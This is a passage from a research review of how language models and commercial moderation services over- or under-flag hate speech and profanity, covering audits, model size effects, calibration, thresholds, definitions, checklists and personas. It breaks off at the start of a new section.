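Even comparing two models with the same base would not completely isolate the effect of preference tuning. Vicuna was trained on replies from ChatGPT, which is preference-tuned, so it may have acquired some of ChatGPT's caution. That might help explain why Vicuna-33B over-assigned on SBIC without any preference tuning of its own.

*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) compares the same 4-billion-parameter model before and after instruction tuning on several hate speech tasks, using the same prompts both times. The tuned version was clearly better. But the tuning used only hate speech tasks, so the result is weak evidence about general instruction tuning, in which such tasks are rare. An overall score also can't show whether the gain came from better recognition of hate speech or from a better threshold for labeling it.

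Developers now also train many models to reason at length before they answer. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tests how well models judge whether text is safe and whether it contains false claims, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning improved overall accuracy but could reduce recall when the operator allowed very few false positives. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with reasoning on still wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe inputs. It became more confident in its mistakes as it reasoned, so raising the threshold removed fewer of them.

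Safety is a different label from offensiveness, so the size of this effect may not carry over. If it did, it would be a serious problem for moderators, because benign posts vastly outnumber abusive ones on most platforms. Wang and Song used models from 2026 but left reasoning at each service's default setting, so their results can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Evidence on whether general-purpose models from the last two years over-flag or under-flag text is mixed, and the bias is mostly mild. In *Beyond Hate*, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate was slightly higher than its false-negative rate, while the Claude models that Yue tested flagged three to four times as many comments as the crowd did. Prevalence could again explain much of that difference. Neither result shows what caused the models' default tendencies, since these models have gone through several kinds of tuning.

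### Whether larger models do better

Four studies seem to give four different answers about size. Some of the disagreement arises because they measure different things.

In the results from Dönmez and colleagues, larger models were not consistently better at the task. From the smallest to the largest model in each family, the average of the accuracies on offensive and on harmless posts rose by 17 points for OPT-IML and 7 for Llama 2-Chat, and fell slightly for Vicuna and Falcon. Errors on harmless posts, however, increased in all four families, most sharply for Vicuna. Some of Llama 2-Chat's increase is due to replies without a usable label, which count as errors.

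Wang, Yu and colleagues found the opposite on harmless Civil Comments posts, where larger models generally had lower false positive rates. The two findings conflict, since both teams measured errors on harmless text. However, the teams used different prompts and datasets, and their models came from partly different generations. The larger models of 2024 may have been better tuned than those of 2023. *Optimus* gives some support to Dönmez and colleagues, as Llama 2-Chat 70B flagged three times as many harmless samples as the 7B model, but all of its models are also old.

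The test by Wang and colleagues also contained no toxic comments, so it can't show whether a larger model has better judgement or just a higher threshold for calling a comment toxic.

Ye and colleagues reported that larger models lost more accuracy when a swear word was added to the end of a harmless sentence. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results because it concerns the drop in accuracy rather than overall accuracy. Suppose a small model's accuracy on harmless sentences falls from 80% to 70%, and a large model's falls from 95% to 80%. The large model is more sensitive to swearing by this measure, but it still makes fewer errors before and after the swear word is added.

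Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 models on Civil Comments and HateXplain and compared their performance on texts that mention religion, race or gender with their performance on texts that don't. They measured equalized odds, which is the gap between the two groups of texts in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. A model that called every text toxic would have a gap of zero, because both rates would be 100% in both groups, so a small gap doesn't rule out an extreme default toward one label.

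Larger models had slightly smaller gaps. The correlation between size and gap was −0.36 on Civil Comments and −0.19 on HateXplain, so size accounts for about 13% and 4% of the variation. On Civil Comments, the gaps generally kept shrinking with more fine-tuning data even after accuracy had levelled off. The models ranged from 12 million to 400 million parameters, all very small by current standards, and they differed in architecture and training data as well as size.

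Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned each model several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The largest model's accuracy on HateXplain barely changed, but its gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A researcher who trained only one small classifier and one large one could easily mistake a chance difference of that size for an effect of model size.

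## Audits of commercial moderation systems

Many websites send each comment to a commercial moderation service, which returns a score or a flag, and then decide what to do with the comment. Outside researchers can audit such a service by sending it texts with known gold labels and measuring how often it errs and on which kinds of text. They can also change one word in a text and see whether the score changes.

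Auditors usually can't find out why a commercial service makes errors. If it flags harmless swearing, the cause might be its training data, the instructions given to its annotators, a filter for banned words that runs before the model, or a low threshold for flagging text. Some vendors don't disclose what kind of system they sell. An audit also describes a service only as it was on the test dates, because the vendor can replace the model at any time.

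| System | Type |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3 | General-purpose language models, given a prompt |
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | Classifier built on a language model with 8 billion parameters |
| Google's text moderation service | Classifier built on PaLM 2, a language model |
| Perspective API | Trained classifier |
| Amazon Comprehend | Trained classifier built on BERT |
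| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Undisclosed architecture |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator | Undisclosed |
| Twitch's AutoMod | Machine learning, details undisclosed |

A moderation endpoint is an online service that returns scores for a fixed set of harms, such as hate and harassment.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven of these systems: the four general-purpose models, the Mistral and OpenAI endpoints, and Perspective. They built hateful sentences from templates that combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society" and, in most cases, a call to act against the group. The templates produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and positive and neutral ones brought the total to about 1.34 million. The groups included Muslims, deaf people, Boomers, anti-vaxxers and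 members of the Ku Klux Klan, and the list contained slurs as well as neutral names.

The general-purpose models received a short prompt that asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and a yes-or-no flag but did not define hate speech. The other systems returned their own scores between 0 and 1. The table shows the average score for the hateful sentences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Average score |
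|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | 0.943 |
| Mistral Large | 0.797 |
| DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's endpoint | between 0.583 and 0.714 |
| GPT-4o | 0.569 |
| Perspective API | 0.514 |

These averages don't show how much each system would block, because the scores measure different things and the systems flag text at different scores. The language models were asked to rate how severe the hate was, so a mild sentence such as "Some Boomers are too sensitive" should get a low rating even from a strict model. A moderation endpoint's score expresses confidence that a text breaks a rule. Fasching and Lelkes estimated that OpenAI's endpoint flags text scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags text scoring above 0.629, so a text that scored 0.5 on both would count as hateful only for OpenAI. GPT-4o gave low ratings but also tended to flag text at lower ratings than Mistral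 Large or DeepSeek did.

Comparing one system's scores for different groups avoids this problem. OpenAI's endpoint gave an average of 0.814 to hateful sentences about Christians and 0.417 to the same sentences about "woke people". Mistral's gave 0.970 and 0.943. A system that follows the usual definition of hate speech would be expected to show a gap like OpenAI's, since religion is a protected characteristic and being woke is not, so the gap isn't necessarily evidence of favouritism. Across all seven systems, average scores were highest for sentences about sexual orientation (0.822) and race (0.786), and lowest for interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.500).

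Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and each language model's labels were highly consistent across them (alpha above 0.9). Prompt wording mattered much more in the tests of 2023 models by Dönmez and colleagues. The newer models may be more stable, or the blunt template sentences may be less ambiguous than real posts.

### Praise that contains a slur

The systems disagreed most about sentences in which a slur was the only sign of hate, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these sentences scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's endpoint gave them scores between 0.018 and 0.142. But the systems largely agreed about the most severe of these slurs when it appeared in hateful sentences. The standard deviation of their scores was only 0.09, compared with more than 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

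Either treatment is defensible. A slur demeans the group regardless of the rest of the sentence, and a Black reader may well find "All [slur] are great people" insulting. The phrasing also sounds like it comes from someone outside the group, because people who reclaim a slur rarely use it to generalize about their own group. Claude's answer would suit a platform that bans slurs outright.

However, the sentence expresses no hostility, and OpenAI's written policy defines hate as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate". A platform with that rule could reasonably allow the sentence, especially if many of its users reclaim slurs. Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as implicit hate, which makes a low score look like a miss. The community members who labelled posts for Chance and Chang assumed that the author belonged to the group, and by their standard flagging friendly use is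 an error. None of the systems had information about who was speaking. Claude also received no policy, so its high scores don't show how it would apply a rule that permits reclaimed slurs.

Some of the "false positives" on positive sentences without slurs are also debatable. Mistral's endpoint gave more than 0.99 to praise of Klan members and white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave 0.03 and 0.02. Many platforms would want to remove praise of the Klan, so OpenAI's score may be worse. Perspective's 0.596 for kind remarks about "stupid people" is easier to call a mistake, and suggests the word "stupid" raised the score. Apart from Mistral's endpoint and Perspective, which averaged about 0.1, the systems averaged less than 0.02 on positive sentences without slurs.

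The paper's sample sentences contain no ordinary swear words, so these results apply to slurs and group names, not profanity. Mistral Large often refused to rate sentences with slurs, which makes its results on them less certain.

### Five services on human-labelled text

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services between March and August 2024 with about five million queries. They used four datasets, Civil Comments, HateXplain, SBIC and ToxiGen. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written statements about minorities, and the hate in it is usually implicit. Each cell gives the share of hateful or toxic texts the service missed, followed by the share of harmless texts it flagged.

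| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 33% / 6% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

Every service missed much more hate in ToxiGen than in HateXplain, where the hate is mostly explicit, but flagged far fewer of ToxiGen's harmless texts. One would expect this pattern from systems that rely on alarming words. The HateXplain figures probably overstate the false positives, though, because some of the dataset's "normal" posts contain derogatory language about a group.

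OpenAI's 33% miss rate on ToxiGen also looks wrong. Half the texts in the set were hateful, so accuracy should be 100% minus the average of the two error rates, or about 81%. The published accuracy is 70%, which would fit a miss rate of about 54%. The other four services' ToxiGen figures are consistent with one another, so probably just one of OpenAI's numbers is wrong.

A different threshold would help some services more than others. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random hateful text gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements, but it ranked the statements fairly well, with an AUC of 83%, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Google's AUC on Civil Comments was only 67%, so a higher threshold would have removed false positives but also missed many toxic comments. Hartmann and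 colleagues also suspect that thresholds caused some of the errors, and they criticise vendors for giving customers so little help in choosing a threshold.

Perspective's AUC of 97% on Civil Comments is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it appears, because Jigsaw both built Perspective and published that dataset, and because the audit kept only comments on which all annotators agreed. This excluded the borderline cases where most disputes about rudeness arise.

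### Which harmless texts the five services flagged

Hartmann and colleagues read 928 of the false positives on HateXplain and ToxiGen and classified each by its apparent cause. They used SHAP, a method that hides words in different combinations and estimates how much each word contributes to the score. The table gives the main categories as shares of each service's false positives.

| Apparent cause | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
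|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description, such as a report of discrimination | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Slurs | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Profanity | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Counter-speech opposes hate, often by quoting it. Amazon's moderation service flagged one example, a post from the HateXplain dataset complaining that white people use a slur, laugh it off and point to their Black friends.

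Profanity caused few of these errors, and group names and slurs caused many more. However, these figures are shares of errors, not error rates, and they depend on what the datasets contain. ToxiGen's statements were about minority groups and often lacked obvious trigger words, so they provided few tests of how the services handle profanity. Perspective's 0% for reclaimed slurs does not show that it handles them well, because the figure comes from only 92 false positives and Perspective had flagged every reclaimed "n*gga" in HateCheck.

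SHAP analysis showed that swear words raised some scores. In harmless HateXplain posts that the services flagged, "fucked" was among the five words that contributed most to Perspective's errors, and "bitch" was among the top five for Microsoft. The word "gay" was in the top five for Google, Microsoft and Perspective.

A separate test replaced words for dominant groups with words for minorities and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for "LGBTQ". Training data similar to HateXplain may explain this, since 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing the test's neutral minority terms are labeled as hate. But the vendors don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check this.

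The researchers also read 1,086 texts that the services had missed. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses, and unfamiliar names for a group accounted for another 8% to 15%. Positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" lowered some scores. The coders disagreed with the gold label on 7% to 12% of the misses and 2% to 13% of the false positives, so some of the services' apparent errors were labeling errors in the datasets.

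### Twitch's AutoMod

AutoMod, a moderation tool on the live video site Twitch, holds back viewers' chat messages that break rules the streamer has chosen. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues set up private Twitch channels and had bots send more than 107,000 messages from four datasets in December 2024 and January 2025. They set AutoMod's four filters for discrimination and slurs to maximum strength. They did not test its separate profanity filter.

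| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall. On DynaHate it blocked hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so its d′ was zero. DynaHate is an unusually hard test because people wrote its messages to fool classifiers. But even on SBIC posts that every annotator had found offensive, AutoMod caught only 19%.

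A streamer would have gained little protection from implicit hate by turning the filters up to maximum. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the share of hateful messages caught rose from 5.3% at the lowest active setting to 6.4% at the highest.

To see whether profanity played a role, Shukla and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B which of the messages AutoMod handled wrongly contained swear words. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained none, while 73% of the harmless DynaHate messages it blocked contained at least one. The first figure is weak evidence because much of the test was implicit hate, which contains no profanity by definition, so a filter that ignored swearing could have produced the same result. The second is stronger evidence. AutoMod probably blocked harmless DynaHate messages with swearing more often than those without, since it seems unlikely that nearly three quarters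 of all the harmless messages in DynaHate contain swear words. The prompt didn't tell Llama whether a slur counts as a swear word, so the 73% may count slurs too.

Editing the messages gave much better evidence about the effect of slurs. The team chose 110 offensive SBIC posts that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed, then replaced the group names in them with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod caught all 110 edited posts, although the originals were already hateful and should have been caught too.

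AutoMod also blocked harmless messages that contained slurs and similar words. Twitch's guidelines allow otherwise forbidden words when they are clearly used in an empowering way or as terms of endearment. The researchers took 20 sensitive terms from SBIC and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences with them, some educational and some empowering. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at its middle setting and 98.5% at maximum. It blocked 16% of ordinary harmless messages, so the sensitive terms almost certainly caused most of the blocking. A streamer can allow individual words, but AutoMod would presumably then let them through in hateful messages too.

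AutoMod also seems to classify each message on its own. When the bots sent 100 hateful messages, it blocked 35, and it blocked the same 35 when the bots mixed in 100 harmless ones. This is a weak test of whether AutoMod uses context, since the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones.

Some messages disappeared without reaching either the chat or AutoMod's queue. Most contained specific slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that a site-wide word list removed them first. More than half of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender disappeared this way, compared with 1.5% of the misogynistic ones. Because a customer sees only that a message is gone, the audit can show that slurs get messages removed, but not how many of these removals are due to machine learning and how many to a simple list.

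Seven language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters did better than AutoMod when given Twitch's guidelines in their prompts. AutoMod's results therefore come from Twitch's system, not from a limit on automated moderation at the time. But live chat needs very fast answers, which may limit the size of model Twitch can use.

### Perspective API's record

Perspective was free and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Swearing raised its toxicity score, even though it also returned a separate profanity score that sites could use to block swearing.

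The data-labelling company Surge AI tested Jigsaw's Perspective on real posts that contained swearing. Its staff collected 500 that they considered harmless, such as "Fuck yeah!!!!!", and 500 that they considered toxic. Perspective gave a toxicity score above 0.9 to 61% of the harmless posts and 87% of the toxic ones. According to Surge AI, Jigsaw's instructions told annotators not to label positive swearing as toxic.

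Most swearing is harmless, so wrongly flagged posts can outnumber correctly flagged ones. Suppose a site has 1,000 posts with swearing, 800 harmless and 200 toxic. At Surge AI's rates, Perspective would flag 488 of the harmless posts and 174 of the toxic ones, so about three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

Surge AI also removed the swearing from a few posts. "Holy shit. This album is fucking amazing!" scored 0.93, while "Holy cow. This album is amazing" scored 0.25. This agrees with the masking experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which hiding the swear word greatly reduced Perspective's false positives. Surge AI's figures need some caution because the company had a commercial interest in the result: it sells human labelling, and its article blames the problem on poor labels. Its own staff also chose the posts and decided which were harmless.

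The article is undated, so the 61% may describe a version of Perspective that no longer exists. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without fixed version numbers or a complete list of changes. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for toxic language in AI systems. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a toxicity ranking.

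Perspective's scores also made it likely that ordinary websites would label too many comments as toxic, because Jigsaw had adjusted the scores to a dataset that was half toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 had meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean a 44% chance on a site like Civil Comments, where 8% of comments are toxic. Multiplying the odds of 9 to 1 by 8/92 gives odds of about 0.78 to 1, which is a 44% chance.

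These errors may also have affected language models. Google and DeepMind used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, so their models may have seen fewer of the harmless posts it flagged. Researchers then used Perspective to measure how toxic language models were, but those scores could not show what the same tool had removed. Nobody outside Jigsaw can trace the biases to a cause, because the company never documented who its annotators were.

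Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company's stated reasons are that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can compare with the output of new systems. But researchers won't be able to get Perspective scores for new texts or edited versions of old ones, so they won't be able to repeat tests like Surge AI's.

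### Replacements and audits from 2026

Jigsaw has not named a successor. The main candidates are OpenAI's moderation endpoint (also free), guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the open classifier Detoxify, and general-purpose language models with a prompt.

Detoxify is unlikely to solve the problem with swearing. Its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data, and they warn in the documentation that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Results from OpenAI's moderation endpoint can be hard to compare over time, as Perspective's were, because the default name, omni-moderation-latest, can point to a new model at any time. Researchers can avoid this by requesting a dated version.

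Some websites have already switched to general-purpose models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support forum thread for the discussion software Discourse, a reply recommends a feature that has a language model sort posts under instructions written for each community. One user found that Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for their forum, and another suggested trying a newer version. A site that changes models also gets a new threshold for flagging posts, which it probably won't measure.

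*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared Perspective with OpenAI's current endpoint and its predecessor, setting each system's threshold to the value that gave the best F1. On machine-written texts about 34 groups, both OpenAI versions had an F1 of 0.84 and Perspective had 0.82. On posts written by people, the current endpoint scored 0.52 and Perspective 0.48. F1 depends on the share of texts that are hateful, so the drop doesn't prove that the systems are worse on human writing. A site that replaced Perspective with the OpenAI endpoint would probably not see a large improvement.

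Nearly all the detectors did badly on texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so 15% of its flags were right. One false positive began "Gay people are awesome". Becker and colleagues did not find this problem when they ran the same analysis on the results of the study they were replicating, and they attribute the problem to their own thresholds. A threshold that gives the best overall F1 can evidently be far too low for texts about one group.

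Chance and Chang compared some of the new systems with the systems' own written policies. Llama Guard 3's policy forbids content that demeans people for characteristics such as race. Friendly use of a reclaimed slur doesn't do this, but the model still flagged posts with slurs against Black people and gay men most strongly, even when the use was reclaimed, and almost always gave "hate" as the category. OpenAI's endpoint often gave raised hate or harassment scores to posts that community members considered reclaimed, and gave scores near zero to many derogatory posts with the slur against women. So the low scores that Fasching and Lelkes found for praise with slurs don't carry over to the way people actually use these words. Chance and Chang also discuss written explanations from OpenAI's endpoint, although they describe it as returning only scores, and those parts of their results are hard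 to interpret.

As a group, systems built for moderation did no better than general-purpose models. ShieldGemma beat the Gemma model it came from, Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3 were nearly tied, and WildGuard came last. Customers therefore can't assume that a product labeled "moderation" will handle slurs well.

The most direct recent evidence on swearing comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which tested hate speech detectors on tweets in several languages. Of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, on average 38% were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group. Even a platform that acted only on the detectors' most confident flags would therefore have been wrong at least 38% of the time under a rule against hate speech. Some of those tweets may still have been abusive towards individuals.

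These 2026 audits provide little evidence about the newest models. Becker and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's endpoint from September 2024, and the guard models in Chance and Chang's audit are about as old. The audits can help someone choose among the established replacements for Perspective, but a site that uses a general-purpose model from late 2026 would have to test that model on its own posts.

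## Attempts to correct the labels

If a model leans towards one label whatever the text, an operator can correct its probabilities without retraining it. Zhao and colleagues proposed the best-known method, contextual calibration, in the paper that tested GPT-3 with "N/A". It has four steps:

1. Replace the post in the prompt with a content-free input such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label. Suppose "offensive" gets 0.7 and "harmless" gets 0.3.
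2. Put the real post in the prompt. Suppose the probabilities are now 0.65 and 0.35.
3. Divide each probability by its content-free value, which gives 0.65 / 0.7 = 0.93 and 0.35 / 0.3 = 1.17.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1. "Offensive" becomes 0.93 / (0.93 + 1.17) = 0.44, and "harmless" becomes 0.56.

The label changes from "offensive" to "harmless". This makes sense because the post made the model slightly less likely to answer "offensive" than it was with no post.

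The calculation has the same effect as raising the cutoff for "offensive" from 0.5 to 0.7. Later methods choose the reference point differently, but *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* points out that they also move only one cutoff. They can therefore change how many posts a model flags, but not how it ranks posts by offensiveness. The table applies the same correction to three sentences with invented probabilities.

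| Sentence | "Offensive" before | "Offensive" after |
|---|---|---|
| The train is late again. | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| The fucking train is late again. | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve. | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The swear word multiplies the odds of "offensive" by six both before and after the correction. The model still flags the complaint, and it now misses the slogan, which it had labelled correctly. No cutoff could label both correctly, because the complaint scores higher than the slogan. In practice, Claude Haiku still over-flagged comments containing "you" after Yue matched its total number of flags to the crowd's.

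### Measured gains from calibration

Fei and colleagues replaced "N/A" with random words from the dataset. They averaged the label probabilities over 20 of these random-word texts, each as long as a typical post, and used the averages in the division step. The table shows macro F1 with eight labelled examples in the prompt. The forum posts come from a white supremacist site.

| Dataset | Model | Uncorrected | "N/A" | Random words from the dataset |
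|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | GPT-J | 32.8% | 36.4% | 61.2% |
| Hateful tweets | GPT-3 | 36.8% | 49.5% | 59.0% |
| Offensive tweets | GPT-J | 59.4% | 51.0% | 68.3% |
| Offensive tweets | GPT-3 | 59.3% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| Forum posts | GPT-J | 51.5% | 41.6% | 57.3% |
| Forum posts | GPT-3 | 49.9% | 47.0% | 52.0% |

The largest gain came where the uncorrected model had favored one label most strongly. GPT-J had labeled most of the tweets in the first dataset hateful, and a model that gives every text the same label scores about 33% on a balanced set. The corrected score of 61% is still mediocre.

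Calibration with "N/A" made half of these results worse. It did more damage when the prompt contained no examples, and many people use these models that way. On average across three tweet datasets (hate, irony and offence), it cut GPT-J's macro F1 from 56% to 31% and GPT-3's from 52% to 36%. Calibration with random words from the dataset raised the two scores to 66% and 61%.

The better method may still miss some implicit hate. Given random words from the hateful tweets, the model assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95, so a tweet needs more than 0.95 to keep that label. If swear words and slurs in the dataset raised that probability, they also raised the cutoff for tweets without them. Macro F1 can't show whether this happened.

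Another option is to set the cutoff at the average score of a batch of real posts, as in *Batch Calibration*. This can flag far too many posts when offensive ones are rare. Suppose 8% of comments are toxic, as on Civil Comments, and a classifier separates them well, with a d′ of 2. The average score is then close to the harmless average, and the classifier flags about 48% of all comments, six times the share that are toxic.

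*RBCorr* (2026) avoids this by taking the average from about 100 labelled questions with equal numbers of each answer. Its tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3 used general knowledge and reasoning questions, not hate speech. Still, the results suggest that instruction-tuned models benefit less than base models. The correction raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 29 points, and that of the instruction-tuned version by at most 6 points.

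The corrections also transferred poorly. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. Only 22% of transfers to another dataset and 10% of transfers to another model or prompt succeeded. An operator who changes the prompt therefore needs to recalibrate.

### Choosing a threshold

The operator can set the cutoff directly for systems that return a score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are offensive and a classifier again has a d′ of 2.

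| Cutoff | Offensive posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 7 | 278 | 25% |
| Low | 16 | 143 | 37% |
| Medium | 31 | 60 | 53% |
| High | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Very high | 69 | 6 | 84% |

The high cutoff gives the fewest errors in total, but it misses half of the offensive posts. The best row depends on how much worse it is to leave up an attack than to remove a complaint about a train.

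The trade-off is much worse on a real platform. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day, and only 0.29% were hateful. The 3.2% of tweets that the best classifiers scored highest contained about half of the hateful ones. If a platform flagged that 3.2%, about one flag in 22 would be correct, and the platform would miss the other half of the hateful tweets. GPT-5.1, which gave a label and no score, reached high recall only with very low precision.

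Raising the cutoff doesn't solve the problem with swearing either, because many of the highest-scoring tweets were profane but not hateful. Tonneau and colleagues recommend that people review the top-scoring tweets instead of moderating them automatically. In their simulation, the moderators Twitter reported having could reduce users' exposure to hate by about a quarter. Reducing exposure by 80% in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

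### Definitions in the prompt

A written definition might help if a model errs because it understands "hateful" differently from the annotators. In a bachelor's thesis, *Alignment of Large Language Models’ Responses to Subjective Variations in Hate Speech*, Bunovska (2026) tested six definitions with two small models, Flan-T5-XL and Qwen2.5-3B, on 3,634 sentences, most of them from HateCheck. Bunovska relabelled the sentences for each definition so that a model wouldn't be marked wrong for following a law that leaves out a group.

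Two of the definitions, from Croatian law and Meta's platform policy, evidently led to the same gold labels, because the models' scores without a definition are identical for both. This makes it possible to estimate error counts from the published figures. There were about 1,360 harmless and 2,280 hateful sentences.

| Model | Definition in the prompt | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
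|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | None | 575 | 145 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Croatian law | 390 | 220 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Meta's policy | 440 | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 895 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Croatian law | 755 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Meta's policy | 950 | 10 |

In three of the four cases, a definition reduced false positives but made the model miss more hate. With the Croatian definition, d′ rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 for Flan-T5 and fell from about 2.1 to 1.8 for Qwen. So the definition mostly moved the threshold, much as calibration does, and did little to help the models tell hateful sentences from harmless ones. Meta's policy made Qwen flag even more sentences. Bunovska suggests the policy's length may be the reason, but the experiment didn't vary length.

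None of the six definitions raised F1 by more than 0.05. Even with the most helpful definition, Flan-T5 flagged 29% of the harmless sentences and Qwen 56%. In a check of ten sentences about gender, definitions corrected errors less reliably on negated insults and reclaimed slurs about women. Ten sentences are too few to measure that weakness, but other researchers have found the same problem with reclaimed slurs. The thesis doesn't give separate results for harmless swearing, but Dragomir's tests on Llama 3 showed that the choice of definition can affect how the model labels it.

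### Checklists

A checklist replaces the single question "Is this hate speech?" with several narrower ones. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) uses ten yes-or-no questions, including whether the text targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises anyone, threatens harm or merely quotes hateful language. The model answers each question in a separate call, so its answer to one can't influence the next. A decision tree, a small set of if-then rules learned from labelled data, then turns the ten answers into a label.

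The table compares the checklist with the single question by AUC, which measures how well a system ranks hateful texts above harmless ones. The decision trees were trained on datasets other than the one used for testing.

| Dataset | Mistral 24B, one question | Mistral 24B, checklist | Llama 3.2 1B, one question | Llama 3.2 1B, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.625 | 0.802 | 0.534 | 0.519 |
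| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.686 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.634 |
| ETHOS | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.713 | 0.724 |
| Stormfront | 0.815 | 0.921 | 0.726 | 0.708 |
| HateCheck | 0.877 | 0.956 | 0.718 | 0.743 |

Calibration moves the cutoff but leaves the texts in the same order, so it doesn't change AUC. The checklist raised Mistral's AUC, so it must have helped the model rank hateful texts above harmless ones. It hardly helped the 1B model, which may be too small to answer the questions reliably.

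But the checklist's prompts included examples and an explanation of each question, and its decision tree learned from thousands of labelled texts. The single question had neither advantage, so splitting it up may account for only part of the gain. AUC also can't show whether false positives or false negatives fell more.

It's unclear how much the checklist helps with swearing. The question about a protected target should show at once that the train complaint isn't hateful, but the decision trees gave that question little weight. Girón and colleagues think this is because texts that dehumanise or threaten a group nearly always have a target. The trees relied more on the questions about dehumanisation, threats and slurs, and a swear word can affect those answers. Mistral counted "ain't shit" as both an epithet and dehumanising in a sentence about women. That sentence was hateful, so the final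 label was right, but the same reading could cause an error in a harmless one. Mistral correctly found no slur in another post, which called someone a "loser piece of shit", and the tree labelled it not hateful, but with a probability of only 0.52.

### Personas

Researchers sometimes tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, hoping to imitate different annotators. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) tested this with the 16 types of the Myers–Briggs personality test, which has limited scientific support. On Davidson tweets labelled hateful or offensive, Qwen2.5-7B gave different answers under two personas 63% of the time, although the personas differ in only one of four traits.

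The probabilities show that the personas changed the model's default answer. As an "ESFP", Qwen gave "yes, this is hate speech" a higher probability than "no" for every tweet, although only about 7% of the tweets are hateful according to their gold labels. As an "ENFP", it leaned slightly towards "no". Personality types differed far less in a survey of 293 people who labelled 20 posts. The type that used the hate label most often gave it to 67.5% of the posts, and most types were much closer to the correct 50%.

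People of "feeling" types tended to call more posts hateful, but all four models showed the opposite pattern, giving "yes" a higher score with "thinking" personas. A persona can therefore change how often a model flags posts, but there is little reason to think the new rate matches that of real people with those traits.

### Training on better examples

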